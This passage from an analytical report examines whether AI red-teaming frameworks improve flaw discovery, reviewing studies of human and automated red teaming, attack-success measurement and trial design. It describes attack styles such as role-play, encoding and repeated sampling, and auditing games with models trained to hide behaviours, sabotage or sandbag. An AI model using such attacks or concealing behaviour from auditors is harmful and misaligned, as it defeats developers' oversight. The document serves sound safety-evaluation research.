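The trial is good evidence that a team can follow all the steps, find some real weaknesses and produce reports that managers can use. That roughly matches the institute's aim, which was to make the guide more practical. The institute used the experience to write the annex and the sample reports, and it calls the annex's content "merely an example".

One team's test of one chatbot does not validate the broader hope that the guide will help businesses "conduct red teaming more effectively". A similar team with the same chatbot and amount of time, but no guide, might have found the same three flaws, or more, or fewer. The institute itself warns that the results of manual red teaming may depend on the tester's knowledge and skill, and a single test cannot separate their effect from the guide's.

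### Penetration testing as a precedent

Majumdar and colleagues draw heavily on experience from cybersecurity. They argue that AI red teams concentrate too much on flaws in models and too little on the products, organisations and people around them. They divide a system's life into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team should ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. During design, it should ask how users might rely on the system too much and whether anyone will be able to monitor it.

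This wider scope is sensible, since prompting cannot reveal that a company should not have built a product, but the evidence is weaker. Majumdar and colleagues trace red teaming from Prussian war games to modern security standards and urge AI red teams to learn from "cybersecurity's decades of experience with security testing and reporting". That history shows that many organisations have found red teaming worth keeping. But penetration testers have little evidence about which of their procedures work best, so AI red teams cannot rely on that experience to determine which procedure to follow.

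Majumdar and colleagues say that, when properly applied, red teaming can "substantially maximize the utility and minimize the risks" of an AI system. To test this claim, researchers would have to look at whether red teams changed designs and whether the resulting products caused less harm. Counting findings would be a poor test because, at the inception stage, the best result might be a cancelled project.

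In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors see confidential information about how companies build and run their models. To show that this is possible, they point out that companies already share sensitive information with penetration testers, financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories under carefully controlled terms. The comparison is fair, but it depends only on whether outsiders can keep secrets. It would therefore hold even if penetration-testing methodologies did not affect the number of flaws found, and it does not support any particular audit procedure.

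Brundage and colleagues recommend a standardised process in which auditors choose their own methods and change the scope as problems emerge. Many of the British penetration testers interviewed by Knowles, Baron and McGarr already worked with similar freedom. Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", a concern familiar to penetration testers.

The framework defines four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The first matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of the organisation. The levels describe access and scope, so a high level would not by itself show that the auditors were good at finding problems.

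Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of audit quality, and that governments support a body to oversee auditors. Such assessments could supply much of the missing evidence if they looked at what audits missed as well as how well auditors documented their work. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the subject well, but their employers could gain from more demand for audits.

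### Who requires testing

Governments are asking for outside scrutiny before this evidence exists. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, voluntarily committed to the White House that they would test their models internally and externally before release. The commitments did not name a framework, so each company could choose its own procedure.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, which their own staff may do. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. It can fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

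Such demands give companies a reason to adopt a named framework whether or not it finds more flaws, because a company can explain its testing to an auditor or regulator more easily if it followed a published procedure. PCI DSS gives organisations a similar reason to document a penetration-testing methodology. A framework could therefore become very common without anyone learning how well it works.

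### The case for shared terms and records

A framework could be worth using even if it never led to an extra finding. Buyers of AI red teaming could easily have as much trouble telling firms apart as the British clients of penetration testers did. An agreed set of phases and terms would help them see what each firm offers and compare one year's test with the next.

Records may be even more useful for AI than for ordinary software, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that an attack may fail during an exercise and succeed later, so it tells teams to define success in advance and decide how many times to repeat each attack. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of working, a team that tries once has a 90 per cent chance of seeing the attack fail, but a team that tries 22 times has about a 90 per cent chance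 of seeing it succeed at least once. If the team records only that "the attack failed", readers can't tell how many times it tried. Good records also let the team repeat a successful attack after the repair.

The OWASP AI Exchange also argues for recording coverage. It advises teams to decide beforehand which parts of a system they must test and how thoroughly, then report anything they left out, because "coverage gaps are findings". A client needs to know which areas were not tested, even though a gap in testing doesn't demonstrate a flaw.

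These are good reasons to standardise reports but weaker reasons to standardise the search, and the paperwork takes time. In the jEdit experiments, students spent most of their scripted-testing time writing test cases. The Japanese team had to write dozens of detailed procedures before it attacked the whole chatbot, and it did not report how many hours this took. If the team's total time was fixed, it may have had less left for attacks.

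A company could get many of a framework's benefits at lower cost by adopting only the rules for records, coverage and reports, and letting its red team decide how to search. ISECOM already leaves that decision to penetration testers.

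## Studies of structure in AI red teaming

Several studies of AI red teaming have varied something a framework would specify, such as the instructions, the starting scenarios or the definition of success. Their results give some idea of what a framework might change.

### Instructions assembled from parts

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, describe a Google DeepMind exercise in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a language model in January 2024. Software assembled the instructions for each conversation from up to five parts:

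- a rule from a safety policy, which the red teamer should get the model to break
- how hard to push (low, medium or high)
- a kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information
- a topic, which red teamers chose for themselves before they started
- a demographic group to target, if the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes.

The software chose these values at random, except for the topic. The researchers wanted to correct a weakness of open-ended exercises, in which participants tend to favour flaws they already know or can exploit easily. Participants may attack one part of a model hundreds of times and never test another.

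To see how well STAR covered its target, Weidinger and colleagues compared its conversations with those from two freer exercises, one by the AI company Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacker conference. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each, used software to place similar ones close together, and divided the result into 20 themes. The published counts give these shares:

| | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
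|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations compared | 3,976 | 3,767 | 3,883 |
| Largest theme | Gender and race bias (25%) | Help with malicious acts (21%) | Refusals and AI training (18%) |
| Share in the three largest themes | 56% | 52% | 43% |

By this measure, STAR's conversations were slightly more concentrated than the others. Weidinger and colleagues report "improved coverage" in their abstract but "similar coverage" in the caption to their map of the conversations, and the caption fits the counts better. They conclude, more cautiously, that open-ended instructions did not produce broader coverage than detailed ones.

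STAR provides good evidence that detailed instructions control where people look. Its largest themes were gender and race, as the researchers intended, while DEF CON participants often ended up on passwords and personal data, which were not among that event's main targets. STAR's attacks were also spread fairly evenly across demographic groups, except for three groups from which the researchers could not recruit enough people. However, the number of conversations on a theme does not show how many flaws people found there.

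This was also not a controlled comparison of guided and free work. Everyone in STAR received assembled instructions, so there was no randomly assigned group working without them. The three exercises also used different people, models and goals, any of which could explain the differences in their results. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on existing datasets instead of running a careful experiment.

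Because the software randomly chose which group each person targeted, the researchers also had enough conversations about each combination of race and gender to compare them. They found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than about white men. When participants choose their own targets, a group may have few reported problems only because few people tested it.

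STAR also tested whether personal experience helps red teamers. Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks and outsiders the other half, and their success rates did not differ significantly. Group membership made more difference when people judged the results. Members of the targeted group thought the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50 per cent of the conversations they rated, compared with 41 per cent for outsiders.

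Weidinger and colleagues warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under such specific instructions. They suggest giving specialists the assembled instructions as a starting point instead of a requirement, although they did not test this.

### Open instructions and uneven red teamers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the exercise that produced the Anthropic conversations. In it, 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes. The instructions were deliberately open. The crowdworkers were given a short list of example topics but no definition of harm, and were told to be creative.

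As in penetration testing, some people were much better at attacking than others. About 50 workers made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. A few workers kept reusing one template, changing only a word or two, probably because Anthropic paid them for each set of conversations they completed. A rule against near-duplicates would have prevented this without restricting the choice of topic.

The crowd also missed some types of attack. Nobody tried to get the models to write harmful programs, although their training data included some computer code. Anthropic's staff found a successful type of role-play attack that does not appear in the crowd's data. Ganguli and colleagues could have mentioned code in the instructions but preferred to say less and encourage creativity. They write that "it is unclear how to strike the right balance". A fixed list would have had gaps too, since reviewers who sorted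 a sample of the attacks into 20 categories often had to use "Other".

People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations on the same five-point scale that the original red teamers had used. Agreement among all four raters was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

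Automated judges have not solved this problem. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, half from each of two models. The success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the evaluator and the model. One evaluator rated the older model as more vulnerable, another the newer one, and a human reviewer found little difference between the models. The eight evaluators agreed on 928 responses and disagreed on the other 112.

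Some of these differences came from mistakes, such as an evaluator that flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Others came from different definitions of success. One evaluator counted any response that did not contain a refusal, while others looked for unsafe content. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. A framework that made teams state a definition would fix this problem, but it could also change a team's success rate even if its attacks stayed the same.

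### Public exercises

Public exercises recruit many people from outside AI companies, partly in the hope that a more varied group will find more varied problems. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three that the non-profit Humane Intelligence helped to run in late 2024:

| Exercise | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| NIST pilot, online | 457 adults living in the US | Make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make errors and a film guide reveal spoilers |
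| CAMLIS security conference, in person | Drawn from the 30 top scorers in the NIST pilot | Attack office software in six risk categories |
| Singapore challenge, online and in person | People from nine countries | Find cultural bias in nine languages |

The instructions were more structured in the second exercise than in the first. In the NIST pilot, participants had three scenarios and tried to produce as many violations as possible. At CAMLIS, they worked through six categories from a NIST list of AI risks and also had to say how useful the list was for red teaming. But the CAMLIS participants were those who had done best in the pilot, and they attacked different products, so even if they found more violations, that wouldn't show that the list was the reason.

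Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises produce meaningful results and can work in many countries. The Singapore exercise produced data for building new tests, and the country's government is now working on those tests. Kennedy and colleagues also argue that popular lists of risks are too general to use without adapting them to local norms and languages. That is a plausible reason to recruit local people, but a comparison with a standard list, on the same models, would be needed to show how much local knowledge adds.

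The DEF CON data in the STAR comparison suggest that scale alone does not ensure coverage. According to Weidinger and colleagues, rewarding people for finding easily identified harms can make them concentrate on those harms even more. A public exercise that counts violations may therefore need to reward people for trying neglected areas.

### Guided, free and automated work

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing free and guided red teaming. In this small study, 11 people who test AI systems professionally each completed three sessions. In one, they spent about ten minutes rewriting three prompts however they liked. In another, also about ten minutes long, they used a tool with fixed lists of risk categories and attack styles. In the last, which took about 30 minutes, they wrote "personas", short descriptions of imaginary or real users, and a language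 model rewrote the prompts from each persona's point of view.

Participants liked the guidance. One wished the lists had been available in the first session, and all said that the personas led to prompts they would not have thought of. But everyone did the sessions in the same order, which favoured guidance because they had practised before they received any help. The last session was also three times as long as the first. In the OpenMRS study, the order instead favoured free exploration, because the students did it after a term of written tests.

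Participants were more reluctant to pursue harmful content when they wrote as themselves than when they invented a character. One said that writing in the first person "felt too close and I kept pulling back". A procedure that asks people to imagine an attacker might therefore make them more thorough, a benefit that a count of findings might miss. However, 11 interviews cannot show how large the effect is.

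*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares manual and automated attacks using far more data, but also without random assignment. It analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with security puzzles based on language models. Users who automated at least part of their work on a puzzle solved it in 69.5 per cent of cases, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked by hand. When manual users succeeded, they were often faster, especially on puzzles that needed a creative idea.

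Users chose how to work, and those who can write a program to attack a model are probably more skilled and more determined than average. The researchers first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after five attempts counted as a failure of manual work. Mulla and colleagues also work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible. Automation may well help people search more systematically, but the gap of 22 percentage points is not a reliable estimate of how much it helps.

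No study seems to compare experts with crowdworkers directly. The closest substitute is STAR's comparison of group members with outsiders, which covers only one kind of knowledge.

### How wording changes an automated red team

Researchers can vary instructions far more easily when the attacker is a language model. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) began *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* by reviewing 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including length (from a single sentence to more than 500 words), the definition of harm and the actions they prohibited. Two exercises that tested the same system for the same kind of harm could have almost nothing in common.

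The researchers then took five sets of instructions from real exercises with people and had a model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. The least detailed version named only a broad area, such as physical harm, and the most detailed named one specific harm within it. For each set, the same attacking model wrote 100 prompts and tried them on five target models. Removing failed responses left 20,812 results.

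| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

All four differences were statistically significant, and the main patterns held when a more advanced model did the attacking. If they also hold for people, a framework that requires a written definition of harm but no examples could lower a team's success rate.

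However, the researchers assigned only the kind of harm and the level of detail. The examples and definitions came with the original five texts, and with so few texts, something else about those that had examples could explain the difference. The 20,812 results also came from just 45 sets of instructions, and the analysis did not fully account for the similarity of attacks written from the same set, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than reported.

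A higher success rate may not mean better red teaming. A model told to look for "physical harm" can choose a mild example that the target will accept, which it can't do if told to pursue one very dangerous subject. On one well-guarded target, the success rate for physical harm was 13.9 per cent with the broad instructions and 5.3 per cent with the most specific ones, but a safety team might still learn more from the specific attacks.

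Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage depends largely on how the exercise is designed. The harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success almost as much as the target model did. If an exercise finds few problems in some area, the reason may therefore be the instructions rather than the model.

Deng and colleagues added personas to an existing automated method, with no human red teamers, and found a trade-off between success and variety in results averaged over six target models. Their diversity score is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

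| Personas used | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| One expert, a historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| One ordinary user, a yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| New expert personas generated for each prompt | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| New ordinary-user personas generated for each prompt | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The single historical revisionist had the most success but made the prompts slightly more alike. A second fixed expert, a political strategist, reduced variety further, to 0.553. Generating new experts kept most of the gain in success and increased variety. The loss of variety with fixed experts resembles the worry that testers who share a checklist will miss the same flaws, and the results suggest that varying the guidance could help. But Deng and colleagues did not count distinct flaws, and differently worded prompts do not necessarily reveal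 different ones.

Background material can matter as much as instructions. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model creates a situation to test another and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. They looked for three kinds of bad behaviour in coding tasks, including reward hacking, defined here as using an unintended workaround on a task that was impossible to do properly.

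When Slater and colleagues gave the auditing model a real program as inspiration, the average reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 with one pair of models and from 3.9 to 1.8 with another. Giving it records of the target's earlier behaviour raised the score with all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase remained when the researchers replaced the records with only the summary of a related paper. The extra material had no consistent effect on the other two behaviours, and the increase disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking differently.

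These changes show that two teams could follow the same broad procedure with the same tool and reach opposite conclusions because of a detail that few frameworks would specify. They are not evidence of how well the models behave in general, because the target models were the same throughout.

### Models with planted flaws

Researchers can seed flaws in AI models too. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another team tries to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a game Marks and others described in 2025, three of four teams found an objective planted in one model. The teams had different access and tools, but the game did not compare procedures. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the result.

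Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator because people cannot repeat the same test once they know the answer. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained the models not to admit to them. The investigator questioned a model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

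With ordinary chat alone, the investigator named the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which automatically generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent. A simpler version of the same tool gave no benefit, partly because the investigator did not use it at all in two-thirds of its runs. A procedure that requires testers to use a tool might therefore help more than one that only recommends it. However, the scores measure only recall, because a run with nine wrong guesses still counted as a success if the tenth was right.

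One of the additions worked much like a fixed list of scenarios. Petri ran 106 standard tests on each model, and the investigator could read the 50 most worrying conversations. The investigator's overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9 per cent, but the change depended on the flaw. It recognised models that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and models that secretly put animal welfare first in 37 of 64, down from 60.

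Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the standard tests. This is some of the most direct evidence for the worry about blind spots, because the standard tests helped with some flaws but made others easier to miss. However, the study used one fairly small model and a limited budget, and its standard tests concentrated on sabotage in high-stakes situations. A broader set of tests, or a rule to explore freely before reading the results, might have avoided the blind spots.

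Other audits show how much results depend on the people involved and the difficulty of the target. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, asked a researcher who regularly audits Anthropic's models to work with such an agent on five models. Three of the models would sabotage the company's work but made no special effort to hide it. The researcher classified all five correctly within two hours, while the agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

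The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence was lost in summaries of thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A written rule to do this might provide much of the benefit, but we can't tell from one experienced auditor's success how much was due to this practice and how much to the auditor's judgement. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, in which the models' makers tried to mislead the auditors. A team classified one of five models correctly, and two of five after it received more access.

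### The missing comparison

Feffer and colleagues say their simulations should encourage studies with people, not replace them. No published study appears to have randomly assigned similar human red teamers to follow a framework or work freely, given both groups the same model, tools and time, and counted the distinct flaws each group found.

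## What a sound test of a red-teaming framework would need

The missing experiment is simple in outline, but small choices in how researchers run it can decide which method performs better. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes three careful comparisons of algorithms for detecting network intrusions, each of which ranked a different type of algorithm first. Le argues that differences in how the researchers ran the tests explain the conflicting rankings better than differences between the algorithms do.

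### Mistakes that usability researchers made first

Usability researchers began comparing their methods in the early 1990s and ran into most of the problems that a trial of a red-teaming framework would face. In *Damaged Merchandise?*, Gray and Salzman (1998) reviewed five influential experiments and concluded that all five had trouble showing that the method caused the difference in results.

One of these, by Jeffries and others, compared four ways of finding problems in a visual interface for the Unix operating system. Four usability specialists each reviewed the interface alone. Three software engineers worked as a team from written guidelines, another team of three used a cognitive walkthrough, and one specialist ran tests with six users. Jeffries and colleagues reported that the specialists' reviews found the most problems with the least effort.

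The specialists had two weeks, though, while the two teams of engineers apparently finished in one sitting. Two of the three engineers with guidelines had already used the software, one for 20 hours and the other for 40. The raters could easily tell which problems came from the user tests. Three of the four methods had a sample size of one, because each team produced a single joint result.

Gray and Salzman also warn about "Wildcards", people so much better or worse than average that their results reflect their own ability more than the method. Chattratichart and Brodie encountered one in *Applying User Testing Data to UEM Performance Metrics*. They randomly assigned ten students to use either a short list of usability principles or the same list plus a profile of problems common on similar websites. One student with the profile found about a third of the problems her group found. She turned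 out to be a working usability engineer, and the researchers left out her report.

That was reasonable, but they made the decision after seeing her results. It is safer to record everyone's experience first, group people with similar experience and randomly assign the members of each group to different methods, as Yu and colleagues did with their pairs of penetration testers. The researchers should also write down beforehand what would justify excluding someone.

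### Three groups with equal time and information

A trial should compare three groups of testers: one that uses the framework, one that works without it, and one that gets only a one-page reminder. The page names the risks the framework covers but none of its steps. The trial needs the reminder group because a reminder did as much as a checklist in the code-review experiment by Braz and colleagues. If the framework group does better than the group without it but only as well as the reminder group, a company could use the page instead of the full framework.

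All participants need the same tools, product description and written policy on what the model must not do. If only the framework group received the policy, the trial would partly measure the benefit of knowing the rules. The time limit should cover reading, planning, testing and writing reports. The jEdit experiments gave very different results depending on whether the time limit included writing test cases, and a framework with many planning steps also takes time to follow. If the framework group needs a training session, the other groups should have one of equal length, perhaps about the product.

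Researchers then have to check whether testers followed the framework. Some testers will skip steps when time runs short, and experienced members of the free group may work through a list from memory. Two people who have not seen the findings could watch screen recordings from all three groups and count how many of the framework's steps each tester completed.

The main analysis should still keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who ignored the framework. Otherwise it would compare the most disciplined members of one group with all the members of another. If hardly anyone followed the framework, the trial would show that handing it out made little difference, but not whether following it would help.

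*Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes* compares usability methods to cooking and argues that researchers should pay more attention to what people actually cook, and how, than to the recipe alone. This suggests a broader objection, that a trial of a whole framework cannot show which of its parts mattered. The trial would still tell a company whether the whole framework is worth adopting, and the recordings would suggest which parts to test separately later.

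### Several targets that do not change

A framework could work well on a chatbot and badly on an agent that can send email, so the trial needs several kinds of target. Each target must stay the same throughout the trial. Providers often update models and their filters, so if the free group tests in March and the framework group in May, the two groups may be attacking different systems. Researchers can avoid this by using private copies of fixed versions and having all groups test in the same weeks.

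The targets should contain both seeded and natural flaws. Seeded flaws are not enough on their own because the result depends on how skilfully the experimenters chose and planted them, and because invented flaws rarely have the variety of real ones (Andre, 2000, *Determining the Effectiveness of the Usability Problem Inspector*).

Someone other than the framework's developers should plant the flaws, because the developers would probably think of the kinds their framework covers. About half of the flaws should fall outside the framework's categories, so that the trial can reveal blind spots. Some flaws should take several steps to find. Researchers can train hidden behaviours into a model and put other flaws in the software around it, such as a confidential file in a chatbot's document collection.

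The law limits what a trial can test. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) points out that testers may not be able to test directly whether a model will produce illegal material, and may have to use lawful substitutes. A trial could also use substitutes, as long as every group used the same ones, but its results would be weaker evidence about the illegal material itself.

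### What counts as a failure, and as one finding

In a penetration test, a successful exploit usually settles whether a flaw is real, but whether a model's answer is a failure depends on a policy, and people can disagree about what the policy forbids. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper from Microsoft, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 prompts that other researchers had written to break AI companies' rules. One was merely a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten prompts about political activities, OpenAI's policy clearly forbade answering one and clearly allowed answering two, and that the other seven were borderline. A red teamer who got answers to all ten could therefore claim ten successes or only one.

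The researchers should finish the trial's policy, including worked examples of borderline cases, before testing starts. At least two judges should then rate each report independently, without knowing which group it came from. A framework's report template would reveal the group, so someone other than the judges should first copy every report into a common format and shuffle them. Gray and Salzman recommend blind ratings, a random or balanced order and a published measure of how well the judges agree.

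Flaws are harder to count in a language model than in other software. Elder and colleagues treated two flaws as separate if a developer could fix one without fixing the other. This rule does not work well for a language model, because there may be no particular line of code to fix, and retraining may remove both failures, only one, or part of each. If a model refuses a plain request for ransomware but complies when the request is put as a role-play, encoded, or written in Welsh, testers could count one finding or three.

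How broadly researchers group problems can change the result of a comparison. Gray and Salzman describe a case study by John and Mashyna in which a cognitive walkthrough identified 18 usability problems and user testing identified 37, with only two specific problems in common. John argued that sorting such problems into broad types, such as "menu problems", makes methods appear to agree more than they do.

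A trial could count findings both ways. The narrow count would treat each combination of a harm and an attack technique as a separate finding, which gives three in the ransomware example, while the broad count would include each harm only once. If the framework group scored higher than the comparison group on the narrow count but lower on the broad one, it would have found more combinations but covered fewer harms.

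Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the researchers should also repeat every reported attack a fixed number of times in new conversations. The repeats show how reliably the attack works and keep testers from gaining an advantage by presenting a lucky answer as a reliable method. A real attack can still fail on every repeat, so if the tester's recording shows a harmful answer, the researchers should keep the finding and label it as rare.

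### Formulas for recall and precision

If *F* is the set of distinct flaws a tester reports and *R* is the set of real flaws in the target, the tester's real findings are the flaws in both sets, *F* ∩ *R*. With vertical bars for the number of items in a set, the two measures are:

- Recall = |*F* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|
- Precision = |*F* ∩ *R*| / |*F*|

Hartson, Andre and Williges proposed the same measures, recall and precision, for usability methods, calling them "thoroughness" and "validity". In an example from Andre's dissertation, a method has a recall of 50 per cent and a precision of 33 per cent.

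They also multiplied the two to get a single score for "effectiveness", which would be 0.17 here. A red-teaming trial should avoid this, because a tester with 90 per cent recall and 20 per cent precision gets the same score as one with 20 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision. The first would waste the client's time, but the second would miss most of the flaws, which is much worse if the flaws are dangerous.

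Both measures depend on how complete *R* is. Chattratichart and Brodie used the 17 kinds of problem that appeared in tests with users as their list of real problems. Students with the extra profile had 76 per cent recall and 39 per cent precision as a group, compared with 65 and 28 per cent for the others. The profile resembles a framework's list of risks, so this is mildly encouraging, though with so few students the difference in individual precision was not significant (p = 0.086). Any real problem that students reported but users did not encounter counted as a false report, so the true precision of both groups was probably higher.

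Andre shows that precision is meaningless if *R* is the pool of everything the groups reported, because every method then scores 100 per cent by definition. Judges therefore have to check each report against evidence before adding it to the pool.

They should also record why they reject a report, because an extra report of a real flaw wastes less of a client's time than a report of an invented one. Yu and colleagues rejected some candidate findings that were true but did not count as separate findings, so the share they accepted is not a measure of precision.

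### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Even a carefully checked pool of findings leaves out the flaws that everyone missed. The overlap between two groups' findings gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

In the study by Yu and colleagues, the assisted group made 104 distinct findings and the unaided group made 62, with 46 in common. The assisted group therefore found 46 of the unaided group's 62, or 74 per cent. If it also found 74 per cent of all the flaws, its 104 findings imply a total of 104 / 0.74, or about 140. The general formula is:

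Estimated total = (findings of group A × findings of group B) / findings in common

Here the estimated total is 104 × 62 / 46, or about 140 flaws. The two groups found 120 between them (104 + 62 − 46), so they would have missed about 20.

The estimate assumes that the second group is no more likely to find a flaw the first group found than one it missed. This is usually false, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each group has an 80 per cent chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and a 20 per cent chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. On average, each group finds 50 flaws, and 34 of these are found by both (32 easy and two hard). The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 flaws instead of 100. The estimate is too low because both groups tend to find the easy flaws, which makes their searches look more complete than they are.

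The flaws in the network that Yu and colleagues studied varied widely in difficulty, since only three unaided testers got past the firewall. The autonomous run offers a rough check on the estimate of 140 flaws. If the two groups had missed only about 20 of 140, about three of the run's 22 findings should have been new, but eight were not among the groups' 120. Applying the formula to the run and the combined groups gives 120 × 22 / 14, or about 189. That figure may be too high, because the agent kept working on one web application, SeaCMS, and may have found flaws there that people had no reason to pursue. Still, 140 is better read as a low estimate of the number of flaws in the network.

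The estimate can also be too high if the two groups search in different places. A framework may deliberately send people to places that testers working without it ignore, which would reduce the overlap between the groups' findings. Researchers could reduce this problem by randomly splitting all the testers into two mixed halves and comparing those. The seeded flaws provide another check. If the formula estimates 15 seeded flaws when the researchers planted 25, its estimate for the natural ones is probably too low as well.

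### When two attack success rates can be compared

Attack success rates are a convenient outcome for a trial because red teams already report them, but Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing them. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

Their main example of a comparison that fails the first condition is a study of an attack called Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings a model uses to produce text. Its developers reported a success rate of 89 per cent, against 31 per cent for a rival attack on the same model. But for their own attack they sampled 392 answers to each harmful request and scored the most promising one, while for the rival they sampled only one. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 98 per cent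 chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition without any attack technique. They sent each of the 160 prompts to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times, at a setting that made its answers more random. For 83 per cent of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88 per cent on that model, although with a different judge.

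A framework that tells testers to repeat each attack could raise their success rate without improving any of the attacks. Persistence may be a real benefit, but the trial should measure it separately by also comparing results with the same number of attempts per attack.

A comparison can fail the second condition even if both groups use the same judge. If *a* is the true success rate, the rate the judge reports will on average be:

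(share of failures it catches) × *a* + (share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true failure rate of 50 per cent. The judge labels 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured failure rate is 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second. This can happen if the judge detects 76 per cent of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its acceptable answers, but detects 90 per cent of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30 per cent of its acceptable answers.

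The same thing could happen between groups in a framework trial. Attacks built from strings of odd characters can make a model produce nonsense, and automated judges sometimes mistake nonsense for harmful content. If the framework recommends such attacks, the group using it may seem more successful than it is. Researchers should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions for every group and target, not just its overall accuracy.

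Counts of failures need similar care. The Technology Coalition, an industry group, points out that 500 harmful outputs mean something very different in 1,000 attempts than in ten million, and that a company may report more failures because its testing has improved. A trial in which every group tests the same model can measure this second effect, because any difference between the groups has to come from the testing, the judging or chance.

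Success rates are still unsuitable as the main outcome, because testers can raise them by repeating easy variations of one attack and because one serious failure is worth fixing whatever the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues say their criticism does not apply to red teaming that only aims to show that a failure is possible.

### How many testers a trial needs

The number of testers needed depends on how much their results vary and on how large an improvement the researchers want to detect. Let *c* be the standard deviation of the testers' results divided by their mean, and let *r* be the relative gain, so *r* = 0.25 means 25 per cent more findings. With *n* testers in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between the group averages, as a share of the mean, is *c*√(2/*n*).

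Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent level if the gain is real. For that, the gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance). Solving for *n* gives:

*n* ≈ 15.7 × (*c*/*r*)²

Detecting a gain half as large therefore takes four times as many testers. A crossover trial, in which each person works once with the framework and once without it, needs fewer testers because it compares each person's two results. If those results have a correlation of 0.5, the whole trial needs half the number of testers that the formula gives for one group.

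| Spread between testers (*c*) | Gain sought | Testers per group | Two groups in all | Crossover in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 16 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 63 | 126 | 32 |
| 1 | 50% | 63 | 126 | 32 |
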